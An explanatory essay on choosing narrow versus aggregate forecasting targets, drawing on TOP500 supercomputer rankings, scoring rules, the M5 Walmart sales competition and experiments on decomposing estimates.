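# Narrow and aggregate targets in forecasting technical systems

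## What makes a forecasting target narrow or aggregate?

A forecasting target is the quantity or event being forecast, together with the rule for determining what happened. A narrow target is a single quantity or event with a specified measurement, such as one machine's score on one test on one date. An aggregate target has many components. It can be a sum, an average, an index, or a broad outcome that depends on many separate developments. The choice of target affects how far off the forecast is likely to be and whether anyone can check it.

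Supercomputers make a convenient example, because engineers have scored them on the same test for decades. In June 2026 TOP500 (2026), a project that ranks 500 of the world's fastest machines twice a year, gave first place to LineShine, a new machine in Shenzhen, China. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion arithmetic operations a second, on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a very large system of linear equations. A forecaster looking ahead to the November list could have picked any of these targets:

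1. LineShine's own HPL score in November. It stayed at 2.198 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).
2. The combined HPL score of all 500 machines. It came to 19.57 exaflops, 4.4% more than in June.
3. Whether one machine would lead three rankings at once: HPL, a second speed test called HPCG, and energy efficiency. None did. LineShine kept first place on HPL while KAIROS, a French machine, kept first place for efficiency, as ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) recounts.
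4. Whether China had become the world's leading technological power. Some people do read the list as a measure of national technological prowess, as WTOP's *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026) notes.

### Breadth and measurement

Those four targets differ in both how many components they have and how well anyone can measure them, so they don't fall on a single scale from precise to vague. The two properties can vary independently. A country's total electricity use is a sum over millions of homes and factories, yet utilities meter it quite well. A coding test produces one number about one system, but that number will be wrong if the test's checker rejects correct programs.

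| | Good measurement | Bad measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One component | LineShine's HPL score | A score from a test with a faulty checker |
| Many components | Total electricity use; the combined HPL score of 500 machines | A nation's technological prowess |

Even "LineShine's speed" is not yet a narrow target, because it doesn't name a test. In June, LineShine scored 22 petaflops on HPCG (TOP500, *HPCG*, 2026), a hundredth of its HPL score. HPCG depends much more than HPL does on how fast a machine moves data through memory. The rankings also differ, with Japan's Fugaku ninth on HPL and third on HPCG.

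Resolution means deciding a question's outcome by a stated rule. The psychologist Philip Tetlock says in *Edge Master Class 2015* (2015) that a rigorous question passes the "clairvoyance test", meaning that nobody can reasonably argue about who was right once the deadline arrives. Such questions are hard to write, as Donald Hobson argued in a comment on the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999's essay *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). He took a proposed question about whether a computer could pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges question it and try to identify it as a machine, and listed ways for the answer to go wrong. The session might be ten minutes too short, or the judges might be incompetent. Most likely, he thought, whoever had a capable system would not bother to run the test, and the question would resolve "no" for a reason unrelated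 to what the system can do.

### How the components combine

The November total is the sum of 500 machines' performance, and dividing it by 500 gives the average. If a forecaster guesses too high for one machine and too low for another, the errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the sizes of the components as well as their number. The five fastest machines add up to 7.37 exaflops, 38% of the total, so errors tend to cancel less than they would if all 500 machines were equally fast.

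When an event requires every condition to hold, a very high HPL score cannot make up for a poor place in the efficiency ranking. Each added condition either lowers the event's probability or leaves it unchanged, even though the extra detail may make the scenario sound more convincing.

"Leading technological power" cannot be calculated until somebody supplies a rule. One option is to define a scale. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attended Tetlock's class, described how NASA replaced vague talk about how good a technology was with "technology readiness levels", numbered steps that run from a laboratory demonstration to use on a mission. Another option is to let a panel of experts decide. Tetlock's example was to ask whether a panel would judge at the end of 2016 that Russia had become more aggressive than in 2015. That question has a clear resolution, but forecasters have to predict the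 panel's judgment as well as Russia's behavior.

Whether a target is narrow or aggregate doesn't depend on how many people forecast it. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, pooled many people's probabilities on single events, which are narrow targets. For most of the 2014 Scottish independence campaign, its best participants together put the chance of a vote for independence at about 15%. One analyst working alone can forecast an aggregate target, such as the output of a whole economy.

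Decomposition is a method of estimating components separately and then combining them. The opposite method is to estimate the whole directly. A forecaster could predict the TOP500 total by extending its past growth or by adding up estimates for the 500 machines, and the target would be the same.

### What makes technical systems hard to predict

New systems have few precedents. LineShine had never appeared on the list before it took first place, so a trend fitted to the listed machines had no data point for it. The list has also had only 68 editions since 1993, which is a reasonable record for forecasting the growth of the total but a poor one for forecasting rare events, such as China's return to first place in June 2026 for the first time since 2017.

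The parts of a system also interact. TOP500 lists LineShine's theoretical peak as 2.736 exaflops, roughly what its processors could deliver if nothing slowed them down. The same processors achieved 80% of that peak on HPL and less than 1% on HPCG. To predict these results, someone who knew every component's specification would still have needed to know which part would limit performance in each task.

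Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that even well-behaved data series sometimes jump, and give a sudden surge in the capabilities of fusion reactors or quantum computers as examples. They want forecasters to practise distinguishing systems in which feedback damps a disturbance from those in which it amplifies one. A threshold in a question's wording causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Germany's JUPITER Booster scored 1.0 exaflops, so a very small change in performance could change the answer to "Will it reach one exaflop?"

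Finally, a measure can drift away from what people wanted it to track. Only 27 new machines entered the November 2026 TOP500 list, the fewest in its history. The TOP500 project, quoted in ITPro, attributes this to growth moving to AI companies' data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in February 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The TOP500 total grew 4.4% in six months, or about 9% a year. The total is as exact as ever, but a forecaster who used it as a proxy for the world's computing power would have been badly wrong.

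### How forecasters keep score

For a numerical target, relative error is the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. A forecast of 20.5 exaflops for the November total would have missed by 0.93 exaflops, a relative error of 0.93 / 19.57, or 4.8%. A forecast of 2.0 exaflops for LineShine would have missed by only 0.198 exaflops, but its relative error would have been 9%. Relative error makes targets of different sizes comparable, but it also makes forecasts of slow-moving quantities look more skillful than they are. Assuming that the total would not change after June would have given an error of 4.2%, lower than that of the 20.5-exaflop forecast.

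A single-number forecast doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A prediction interval gives a range and a probability, such as an 80% chance that the total falls between 18.5 and 21 exaflops. One outcome is almost no evidence of whether 80% was the right figure, but over many such intervals, about eight in ten should contain the outcome. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies in this way, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

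Calibration alone is a low bar, since a forecaster can meet it while saying very little. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, the skill of giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. (Statisticians often call this skill "resolution" too, which has nothing to do with resolving a question.) For a yes-or-no question, Karger and colleagues write the score as

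2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Many forecasters drop the factor of 2, so scores from different places are not always comparable.

Anna and Ben forecast the same twenty questions, ten of which turn out "yes". Anna answers 50% to all of them. Ben answers 90% to ten questions, nine of which turn out "yes", and 10% to the other ten, one of which turns out "yes". Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference between their scores comes from discrimination. Anna scores 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 on every question. Ben scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 on the eighteen questions where he favored the correct answer and 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 on the two where he didn't, for an average of (0.36 + 3.24) / 20 = 0.18.

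The Brier score barely separates different forecasts of very unlikely events. If something happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their scores are 1.96 and 2.00. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic score, ln(f), for extreme risks. It gives −4.6 and −6.9 in this case, and minus infinity to anyone who had called the event impossible.

### Rigour and relevance

All of these scores need resolved questions. Jotto999 asks four things of anyone who claims a forecasting record: forecasts registered in advance, wording clear enough that people agree on what happened, numerical probabilities, and enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Narrow targets with near deadlines can meet these conditions, but decision-makers often want to know about broad outcomes, which mostly can't.

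Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in choosing forecasting questions. In Tetlock's examples, policymakers care whether the eurozone is stable or what China intends, while tournament organisers can ask about Spanish bond yields or a naval clash in the South China Sea. Any one of these narrower questions is easy to dismiss because it reveals so little about the broader issue. Tetlock repeats the critics' comparison with a drunkard who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

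Some relevant questions are too vague to score, and others are clear but resolve too late. Better wording helps only with the vagueness. Karger and colleagues point out that a rigorous answer to the most policy-relevant questions may take decades, by which time it may be too late to act. They recommend a portfolio of questions that resolve cleanly but have doubtful relevance, questions that are plainly relevant but hard to resolve, and clusters of short-run indicators to connect the two.

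The practical importance of the trade-off is less certain. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* lists relevance and cost as two obstacles to the wider use of forecasting methods. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* considers relevance alongside three other explanations: powerful people dislike having their record tracked, a good average record doesn't reassure someone facing a single high-stakes choice, and leaders want to know what to do, while forecasts only cover what will happen. These explanations could all be true, and an institution could ignore relevant forecasts for any of the other three reasons.

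Narrow forecasting is also much harder to fake, as Elizabeth van Nostrand argued in remarks that another reader posted under Jotto999's essay. Someone who makes vague predictions can take credit for whatever happens. She accepted, though, that narrow forecasting suits only a small subset of problems, and often not the most important ones.

### Computers and rockets, seen from 1970

Hobson gave a good test case. Imagine someone in 1970 who says that more future technical progress will be in computers than in rockets. In one sense that person was clearly right, and yet, Hobson argued, it is very hard to turn the claim into an objective question even with hindsight. Jotto999 agreed that a narrow question can lose the spirit of a claim, and answered with a basket of questions that approach it from different angles:

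| Computers | Rockets |
|---|---|
| Computing's share of GDP | Rocketry's share of GDP |
| Growth in the power of the largest computer | Growth in the longest distance a rocket has travelled |
| Growth in the number of people who own a computer | Growth in the number of people who have flown in a rocket |
| Change in computing speed per dollar | Change in dollars per kilo of cargo lifted into space |

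Computers probably come out ahead in all four comparisons, but each comparison has its own flaw. GDP is an aggregate that statisticians measure with great care, but it may miss major technological breakthroughs. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argues that it effectively ignores them, contrasting a roughly sixfold rise in real US GDP since 1960 with laptops, smartphones and an internet connection.

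The second row needs a named test for computers, and the TOP500 list did not exist until 1993. The distance record for rockets in the same row grows every day without any progress in rocketry, because the Voyager 1 probe, which left Earth in 1977, is still coasting outward. In the third row, the growth rate is meaningless because almost nobody owned a computer in 1970, so a plain count would be better. That row also needs a rule for whether a phone counts as a computer.

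Speed per dollar comes closest to what most people would mean by progress, but it still needs a named price series. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* reports recent estimates that computer prices fall by 25 to 45% a year. Over ten years, a 25% yearly fall cuts a price to about 1/18 of its original level, and a 45% fall cuts it to about 1/400.

The basket also has no rule for combining its four answers, so if rockets had won one or two of the questions, two people could accept every resolution and still disagree about the original claim. Nor does it test the reason behind the claim. Hobson's imaginary forecaster argued that engineers could shrink computers by orders of magnitude but not rockets, and none of the four questions is about size. To test that reasoning, someone in 1970 would have needed a fifth question, perhaps one comparing the masses of the lightest computer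 able to run a given program and the lightest rocket able to reach orbit.

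## When is a total easier to predict than its parts?

How much a forecaster's errors cancel in a sum depends on the number and sizes of the components and on how often the errors go in the same direction.

### How errors combine in a sum

Suppose a total has n components, each of size m, and the forecasts of the components are unbiased, so their errors average zero over many attempts. Each forecast has a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) equal to a fraction c of the component's size. The correlation between the errors of any two components is r, which is 0 if knowing one error doesn't help in guessing another, and 1 if every forecast is wrong by the same percentage at the same time.

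The total's error is the sum of the n component errors. Squaring that sum produces n squared errors, which average c²m² each, and n(n − 1) products of two different errors, which average rc²m² each. The total's average squared error is therefore

n c²m² + n(n − 1) r c²m²

Dividing by the square of the total, (nm)², and taking the square root gives

relative error of the total = c × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

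If a total has 25 components, each with an error of c = 40%, and the errors are independent (r = 0), the total's error is 40% / √25 = 8%. If the correlation between the errors is r = 0.3, the total's error is 40% × √(0.3 + 0.7/25), or about 23%.

| Correlation between errors | 1 component | 25 components | 1,000 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 14.8% | 12.7% |
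| 0.3 | 40% | 22.9% | 21.9% |

The bottom row barely improves between 25 components and 1,000 because all the components share part of their error. When r is 0.3, the shared part has a typical size of 40% × √0.3 = 21.9%, and the part specific to each component has a typical size of 33.5%. In a sum of 25, the specific parts partly cancel and shrink to 33.5% / 5 = 6.7% of the total. The shared part has the same sign in every component, so it grows in proportion to the total and stays at 21.9%. Adding components doesn't reduce bias either. If somebody estimates every line of a budget 10% too low, the budget will be 10% too low however many lines it has.

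Errors can also be negatively correlated. When two brands compete for the same customers, a forecaster who guesses too high for one will often guess too low for the other. For two equal brands with c = 40% and r = −0.5, the error on their combined sales is 20%, compared with 28% if the errors were independent.

When components differ in size but have the same relative error, the sum of their squared shares of the total replaces 1/n in the formula. If one component makes up half the total and 24 others split the rest equally, independent errors leave the total with an error of 20%, so the 24 small components reduce the relative error much less than their number suggests.

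The total is easier to predict only in relative terms. If each of the 25 components is worth 4 units and the errors are independent, a forecaster who typically misses a component by 1.6 units (40%) will typically miss the total of 100 by 8 units (8%). Someone who has to pay for the shortfall may not find the total easier to predict, because its absolute error is larger.

### Should a forecaster model the parts?

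Even if the total has the smaller relative error, the best way to forecast it might still be to forecast the components and add them up. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether this works better than forecasting the total directly.

The econometrician Henri Theil argued for modelling the parts, because an equation for the total has to blend components that respond differently to the same cause. Suppose each extra degree of heat raises electricity demand by 5 units in one region and by 1 unit in another. If the average temperature rises by one degree, total demand could rise by 10 units if all the warming is in the first region, by 2 if it is all in the second, or by 6 if both warm equally. Two correct regional equations would predict the total correctly in all three cases, but an equation that uses only the average temperature can't distinguish between them.

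Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches replied in 1960 with "Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?". They argued that nobody has the correct equations for the parts, and that a model of the total can predict the total better when the models of the parts are wrong. Zellner (2009), in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*, calls the article brilliant and provocative, and cites Robert Solow's remark that it ran against the belief in disaggregation, "one of the deep-seated prejudices of the economics profession".

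The formula for the variance of a sum shows how their result can arise. Suppose there are 10,000 firms of equal size, and the business climate accounts for 1% of the variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) in each firm's investment. An economist who models one firm will hardly notice the business climate and may reasonably leave it out. The errors of the 10,000 firm models then have a correlation of about 0.01, which looks negligible. But when the economist adds up the forecasts, the errors specific to each firm mostly cancel out, and the missing business climate accounts for 99% of the error variance in the total. An economist who modeled total investment directly would see the effect of the business climate more clearly than any other influence.

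Pakes (1979), in *Aggregation Effects and Panel Data Estimation Problems*, noted a similar effect in US manufacturing, where the factors behind differences in research spending between industries differed markedly from those behind differences within an industry. By contrast, *Should Aggregate Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969) argued for using disaggregated data even when the components behave differently from one another.

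Grunfeld and Griliches also proposed testing whether the equation for the total or the set of component equations predicts the total better. Pesaran, Kumar and Pierse (1989), in *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, extended the test to allow for components whose errors are correlated with each other.

I think Hendry and Hubrich (2006) give the fairest summary of where the dispute ended up in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*. If the forecaster knows the process that generates the data, adding up component forecasts improves on a forecast from the total's own past. In practice the forecaster has to estimate that process, and then either method can be more accurate. They also suggest forecasting the total directly with a model that includes past values of its components. In theory this should be more accurate than either of the other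 methods, but in their tests on euro area and US inflation, it improved the forecasts only in some situations.

### Forecasts that have to add up

A retailer needs forecasts for each product in each store and for whole departments, states and the company, and these forecasts have to agree with one another. Statisticians call such a set of series a hierarchy. Bottom-up forecasting predicts the smallest series and adds them up. Top-down forecasting predicts the total and divides it among the parts, usually by their past shares. *A machine learning approach for forecasting hierarchical time series* (2020) describes middle-out forecasting, which predicts the series at a level in between, then adds them up for the levels above and divides them for the levels below.

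Reconciliation starts from separate forecasts at every level and adjusts them until they agree. Suppose that the forecast for a total is 100 and the forecasts for its two parts are 60 and 50. The parts add up to 110, so there is a gap of 10. If all three forecasts have errors of the same typical size and those errors are independent, the least-squares solution spreads the gap equally. The total goes up by 3.3 and each part comes down by 3.3:

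103.3 = 56.7 + 46.7 (with rounding)

If the forecasts aren't equally reliable, each one moves in proportion to its error variance. If the total's typical error is twice that of each part, its variance is four times as large. The total then takes four-sixths of the adjustment and rises to 106.7, while the parts fall only to 58.3 and 48.3.

Combining two estimates of the first part gives the same numbers. The direct estimate is 60, and the indirect one is 100 − 50 = 50. The indirect estimate contains the errors of two forecasts, so its variance is twice as large and it gets half the weight. Two-thirds of 60 plus one-third of 50 is 56.7. This cuts the typical error of the first part by 18%. Li (2026) proved in *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* that this equivalence between reconciling and combining forecasts holds in general for minimum-trace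 reconciliation (MinT), a widely used method that picks the unbiased adjustment with the smallest total error variance.

That gain depends on the assumption of equal and independent errors, which *Optimal Combination Forecasts on Retail Multi-Dimensional Sales Data* (2019) describes as impossible to satisfy in a real hierarchy. An unexpected jump in one product's sales makes the forecasts for both that product and total sales too low. MinT can account for such correlations, but the forecaster has to estimate them from past errors.

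Reconciliation also can't detect an error that is consistent across the hierarchy. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that MinT adjusts forecasts based only on gaps between a total and the sum of its parts. Forecasts of 110 for the total and 60 and 50 for its parts already add up, so MinT would leave them unchanged even if all three were 20% too high.

### Walmart's sales at twelve levels

The M5 competition of 2020 tested many of these methods on the same data. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of daily unit sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin. Grouping the sales by store, state, category and department produced 42,840 series at 12 levels, from total sales down to one product in one store. Teams submitted forecasts only for the 30,490 series at the bottom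 level, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for the other levels.

The organisers scored each forecast by dividing its root-mean-square error by the series' typical past day-to-day change, so lower scores are better. In the table, "same day last week" repeats the most recent figure for that weekday. Exponential smoothing is a standard method that gives recent sales more weight than old ones, and the organisers applied it bottom-up.

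| Level | Series | Same day last week | Exponential smoothing | Winning team | Winner's gain over smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sales | 1 | 0.560 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Store | 10 | 0.718 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Department in one store | 70 | 0.888 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 21% |
| Product, all stores | 3,049 | 1.223 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 5% |
| Product in one store | 30,490 | 1.176 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |

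The 50 best teams beat exponential smoothing by an average of 40% at the top level of aggregation and about 3% at the three lowest levels. Sales of one product in one store are sporadic, with many days at zero, and even sophisticated methods could predict little of their variation. At the top level, much of that randomness cancels, leaving the pattern that products share, such as the weekly cycle. Adding up components preserves shared patterns, as it does shared errors, because they don't cancel.

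The scores measure error relative to the typical day-to-day change in sales, not as a percentage of sales, so the table does not show that total sales were four times easier to predict than sales of a single product. Total sales swing a lot within each week, so their typical day-to-day change is large and any method that captures the weekly cycle scores well. Scores also do not always improve with aggregation. The winner did worse on products across all stores (0.966) than on products in single stores (0.884), possibly because a change in demand for a product often affects many stores at once.

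The organisers' benchmarks also support Hendry and Hubrich's view that no method is always best. With exponential smoothing, bottom-up forecasts had a better average score (0.671) than top-down ones (0.720). With ARIMA, another standard family of time-series models, top-down forecasts scored better (0.796) than bottom-up ones (0.908).

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, is less impressed by the sophisticated methods. Only 7.5% of the teams beat bottom-up exponential smoothing, and the winner beat it on just 58.5% of the series. He suspects that simple methods do relatively well on Walmart's data because Walmart keeps prices low and steady and runs few promotions. At a shop with constant special offers, a method that accounts for them should have a larger advantage.

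### When one cause moves every part

A forecaster who trusts a total because the errors in its parts usually cancel could be badly wrong when they stop cancelling. *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition* (Ma and Fildes, 2021) provides a good test of this. Ma and Fildes ran the type of model that most of the leading teams had used on five successive 28-day periods, the last of which decided the competition.

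They built two bottom-up versions. The recursive version used its forecast for one day as an input for the next, and the direct version forecast each day separately. At the bottom level both were very steady, with scores between 0.81 and 0.87 in all five periods. Their scores for total sales were not:

| Period | Recursive, bottom-up | Direct, bottom-up | Middle-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.298 |
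| 2 | 0.558 | 0.550 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.238 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.213 | 0.565 | 0.368 |
| 5 (final) | 0.537 | 0.188 | 0.277 |

Ma and Fildes attribute the swings to changes in the correlations between errors, which events such as extreme weather can cause. The formula for a sum also produces such swings. With 25 components and c fixed at 40%, a rise in r from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the total's error from 12% to 29%, even though no component becomes harder to predict. With 30,490 components of equal size, a correlation of only 0.001 would account for 97% of the total's error variance. The models were trained to minimise the errors of the separate series, so their training did not account for these correlations.

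Their results also make the 53% gain in the earlier table less convincing. When Ma and Fildes reran the winner's combination of six models, its error for total sales was 0.201 in the final period but between 0.455 and 0.540 in three of the other four. The competition weighted all 12 levels equally, so the 154 series at the top nine levels carried three-quarters of the weight in each team's score. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery". The winner's advantage at the bottom level was smaller but much more consistent, with 9 or 10% less error in every period than a simpler regression fitted separately to each series.

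The middle-out model forecast the 70 store-department series, and it was steadier at the top of the hierarchy than either bottom-up model. Reconciling simple regressions at all 12 levels gave a worse average score than plain bottom-up regression in all five periods. But Ma and Fildes did slightly better than middle-out alone when they reconciled the middle-out forecasts for the upper levels with bottom-up forecasts for the lower ones.

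A common cause can upset a total, as the objection says, but that isn't a reason to prefer adding up the parts, because the bottom-up models' results varied most. The working paper *Combining disaggregate forecasts or combining disaggregate information to forecast an aggregate* reaches a compatible theoretical result, that a sudden shift at the time of the forecast makes all the methods less accurate without changing their relative accuracy. The Walmart test is fairly mild, however. All five periods fall in the first half of 2016, and a recession could move sales of many products together for much longer than 28 days.

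### When a smooth total hides offsetting changes

A total can also change little because one part is growing while another shrinks. Such shifts hardly mattered when forecasting Walmart sales over 28 days. Top-down exponential smoothing, which divided forecast total sales among products by their shares in the previous four weeks, scored 0.915 at the bottom level, the same as forecasting all 30,490 series separately. Over several years, however, shares have more time to change.

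Suppose an old technology sells 90 units a year and its sales fall by 5% a year, while a new one sells 10 units and grows by 50% a year. Total sales rise from 100 to 100.5 in the first year. A forecaster who extends that trend will predict 102.5 for the fifth year. If both technologies continue as they began, the true figure will be 145.6, because the new one will have grown from a tenth of sales to more than half. A forecaster who extended each technology's trend separately would have predicted the correct total.

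But the forecast from the parts would have been right only because the 50% growth continued. If growth in the new technology had dropped to 20% after the first year, total sales in the fifth year would have been 100.7. The forecast from the parts would then have been about 45% too high, compared with less than 2% for the forecast from the smooth total.

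## Does estimating the parts separately improve human judgment?

The teams that forecast Walmart's sales had plenty of past data and added up their forecasts of the parts. People often have to estimate a quantity without data, and then they tend to split it into factors and multiply. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea how many copies it would sell in a year, but would agree that the answer lies between 1,000 and 100 million. They might use more of what they know if they first estimated how many people keep exotic animals and then what share of them would subscribe.

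An additive decomposition splits a quantity into parts that sum to the whole, such as a company's sales in each region. A multiplicative decomposition splits it into factors, such as the size of a market and the company's share of it.

### Errors in a product

Suppose someone estimates A, B and C and multiplies them. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the errors add up on a logarithmic scale:

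error in log(ABC) = error in log A + error in log B + error in log C

If the three errors are independent and average zero, their variances add up too. On a base-10 scale, an error of 1.0 means being wrong by a factor of 10, and an error of 0.4 means being wrong by a factor of 2.5. If each factor has a typical error of 0.4, the typical error of the product is

√(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.4²) = √0.48 = 0.69

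which is a factor of 4.9. Someone whose direct estimate would have an error of 1.0 therefore gains by decomposing, while someone whose direct estimate would have an error of 0.3, a factor of 2, does better to leave the question whole.

Adding parts can reduce the relative error of a sum, but each uncertain factor added to a product increases its error. A product of k equally uncertain factors is more accurate than a direct estimate only if each factor's error is less than the direct error divided by √k. With three factors, each factor's error must be below 0.58 if the direct error is 1.0, and below 0.17 if the direct error is 0.3, which means knowing each factor to within about 50%.

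Correlated errors can remove almost all of the advantage of estimating the factors separately. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, the three factors in the example give an error of 0.98, compared with 1.0 for the direct estimate. If all three estimates are too high by a factor of 2.5, their sum is too high by the same factor, but their product is too high by a factor of 2.5³, or about 16. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplicative decomposition is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

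Looking up a factor removes its error. If one of the three factors is the population of the United States and the estimator looks it up, the error of the product falls from 0.69 to 0.57.

### Polaroid film and postcards

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports one of the first experiments on estimating the parts separately. The researchers asked 151 business school students up to five questions each. A random half of each class answered directly, and the other half answered a series of smaller questions, from which the researchers calculated the answer. For example, to estimate how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970, students in the second group estimated the population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those cameras that were Polaroids, the packs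 used per owner and the percentage of film that was color.

The researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller, so a ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact and 5 means it was too high or too low by a factor of five. The table gives the median ratio for each group of students that received the question.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
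| US families | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid color film | 51 million | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

Decomposition did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in only one, by a trivial amount. It was most useful for preventing very large errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones.

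Decomposition helped more on the questions that students found harder. The numbers of families and film packs both have eight digits, but students already knew roughly how many families there were, so decomposition could do little to improve their estimates. On the postcard question, decomposition helped a great deal, but the typical answer was still wrong by a factor of more than 100.

The size of the gain is very uncertain, because each cell had only about 25 students and the direct results for the same tobacco question ranged from 9 to 103. The gain may also depend on who does the decomposing, since the researchers designed the decompositions themselves and chose parts that people were likely to know something about. When 11 students devised their own decompositions of two questions, they did worse on both than 11 students who received ready-made ones, although the differences weren't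 significant.

### When splitting makes estimates worse

In 1994 MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that decomposition, which had a reputation as a safe method, helped only with "extreme and uncertain" quantities, meaning very large numbers that people don't already know. They first reanalyzed an experiment that MacGregor and two colleagues had published in 1988. For six extreme and uncertain quantities, decomposition cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For five smaller quantities on which people broadly agreed, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. These figures come from group averages, in which many individual errors had cancelled out.

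They then ran a new experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates across 10 problems. The error ratios are geometric means for individuals, and the last column divides one ratio by the other.

| Quantity | Direct | Decomposed | Effect of decomposition on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seven or more digits* | | | |
| US car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 times smaller |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 | 20 times smaller |
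| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 times smaller |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 times smaller |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 times smaller |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 times larger |
| *Four digits or fewer* | | | |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 times smaller |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 times larger |
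| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 | 1.9 times larger |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 | 9.6 times larger |

Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities, though the gains for pants and shoes weren't significant. It hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report roughly a 20-fold improvement for the large quantities and a 458% increase in error for the small ones, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other, which overstates both effects. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about 4-fold for the large quantities and a median error about 1.5 times larger for the small ones.

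The number of digits is an awkward criterion because it depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco has four digits in miles and nine in inches. The bank failures example is more informative. People's direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten, so the number was uncertain, but decomposition still made the estimates worse.

As in the calculation with logarithms, decomposition helps only when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The wheat question met that condition. The estimates at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 3.3 powers of ten in the direct group, but by only 0.9 with decomposition. On the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, and the errors in the parts weren't independent. Multiplying the parts widened the gap from 1.0 to 2.1 powers of ten.

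MacGregor and Armstrong suggest testing the condition in advance by asking about 20 people and comparing how widely their answers vary under each method. They advise using direct estimates if those vary less. This test can fail when people agree on a wrong answer. The middle half of the direct estimates for car accidents ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, while the true figure was 24.1 million. The decomposed estimates varied more, so following the advice would have meant rejecting decomposition on the question where it helped most.

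(The 50-fold gain on that question does seem too large. A quarter of the decomposed estimates were at or below 1.2 million and another quarter were at or above 63 million, which would put their average error ratio at 2.7 or more, not 1.9. That would still be a gain of up to 35-fold.)

People who made direct estimates expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. The decomposition group expected 33% and got 9%. Decomposition made people slightly less overconfident, but it didn't make close answers more common. It seems to help people find the right order of magnitude but does little for precision.

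### Judging a total or judging its parts

People who forecast sales by eye can also either judge the total directly or add up their judgments of the parts. Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, in *The Sum and Its Parts*, compared the two methods with hundreds of students and a small group of professional forecasters. Each participant saw 80 periods of simulated sales and then made 30 forecasts, one period at a time. Some forecast the combined sales of two products, and others forecast each product separately.

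Each product's sales followed a level that drifted over time, plus temporary noise. The researchers varied whether the two products' lasting changes moved together or in opposite directions, and did the same for the noise. An ideal forecaster would have done equally well with either method in every condition, so any difference between the methods had to come from human judgment.

| How the two products moved | Ideal forecaster | Total judged directly | Sum of two judgments |
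|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70.9 | 88.7 | 82.9 to 84.4 |
| Changes and noise both together | 97.9 | 124.4 | 111.7 to 120.4 |
| Changes and noise both opposite | 17.6 | 19.2 | 39.3 to 59.1 |
| Changes together, noise opposite | 60.2 | 70.6 | 72.0 to 75.4 |
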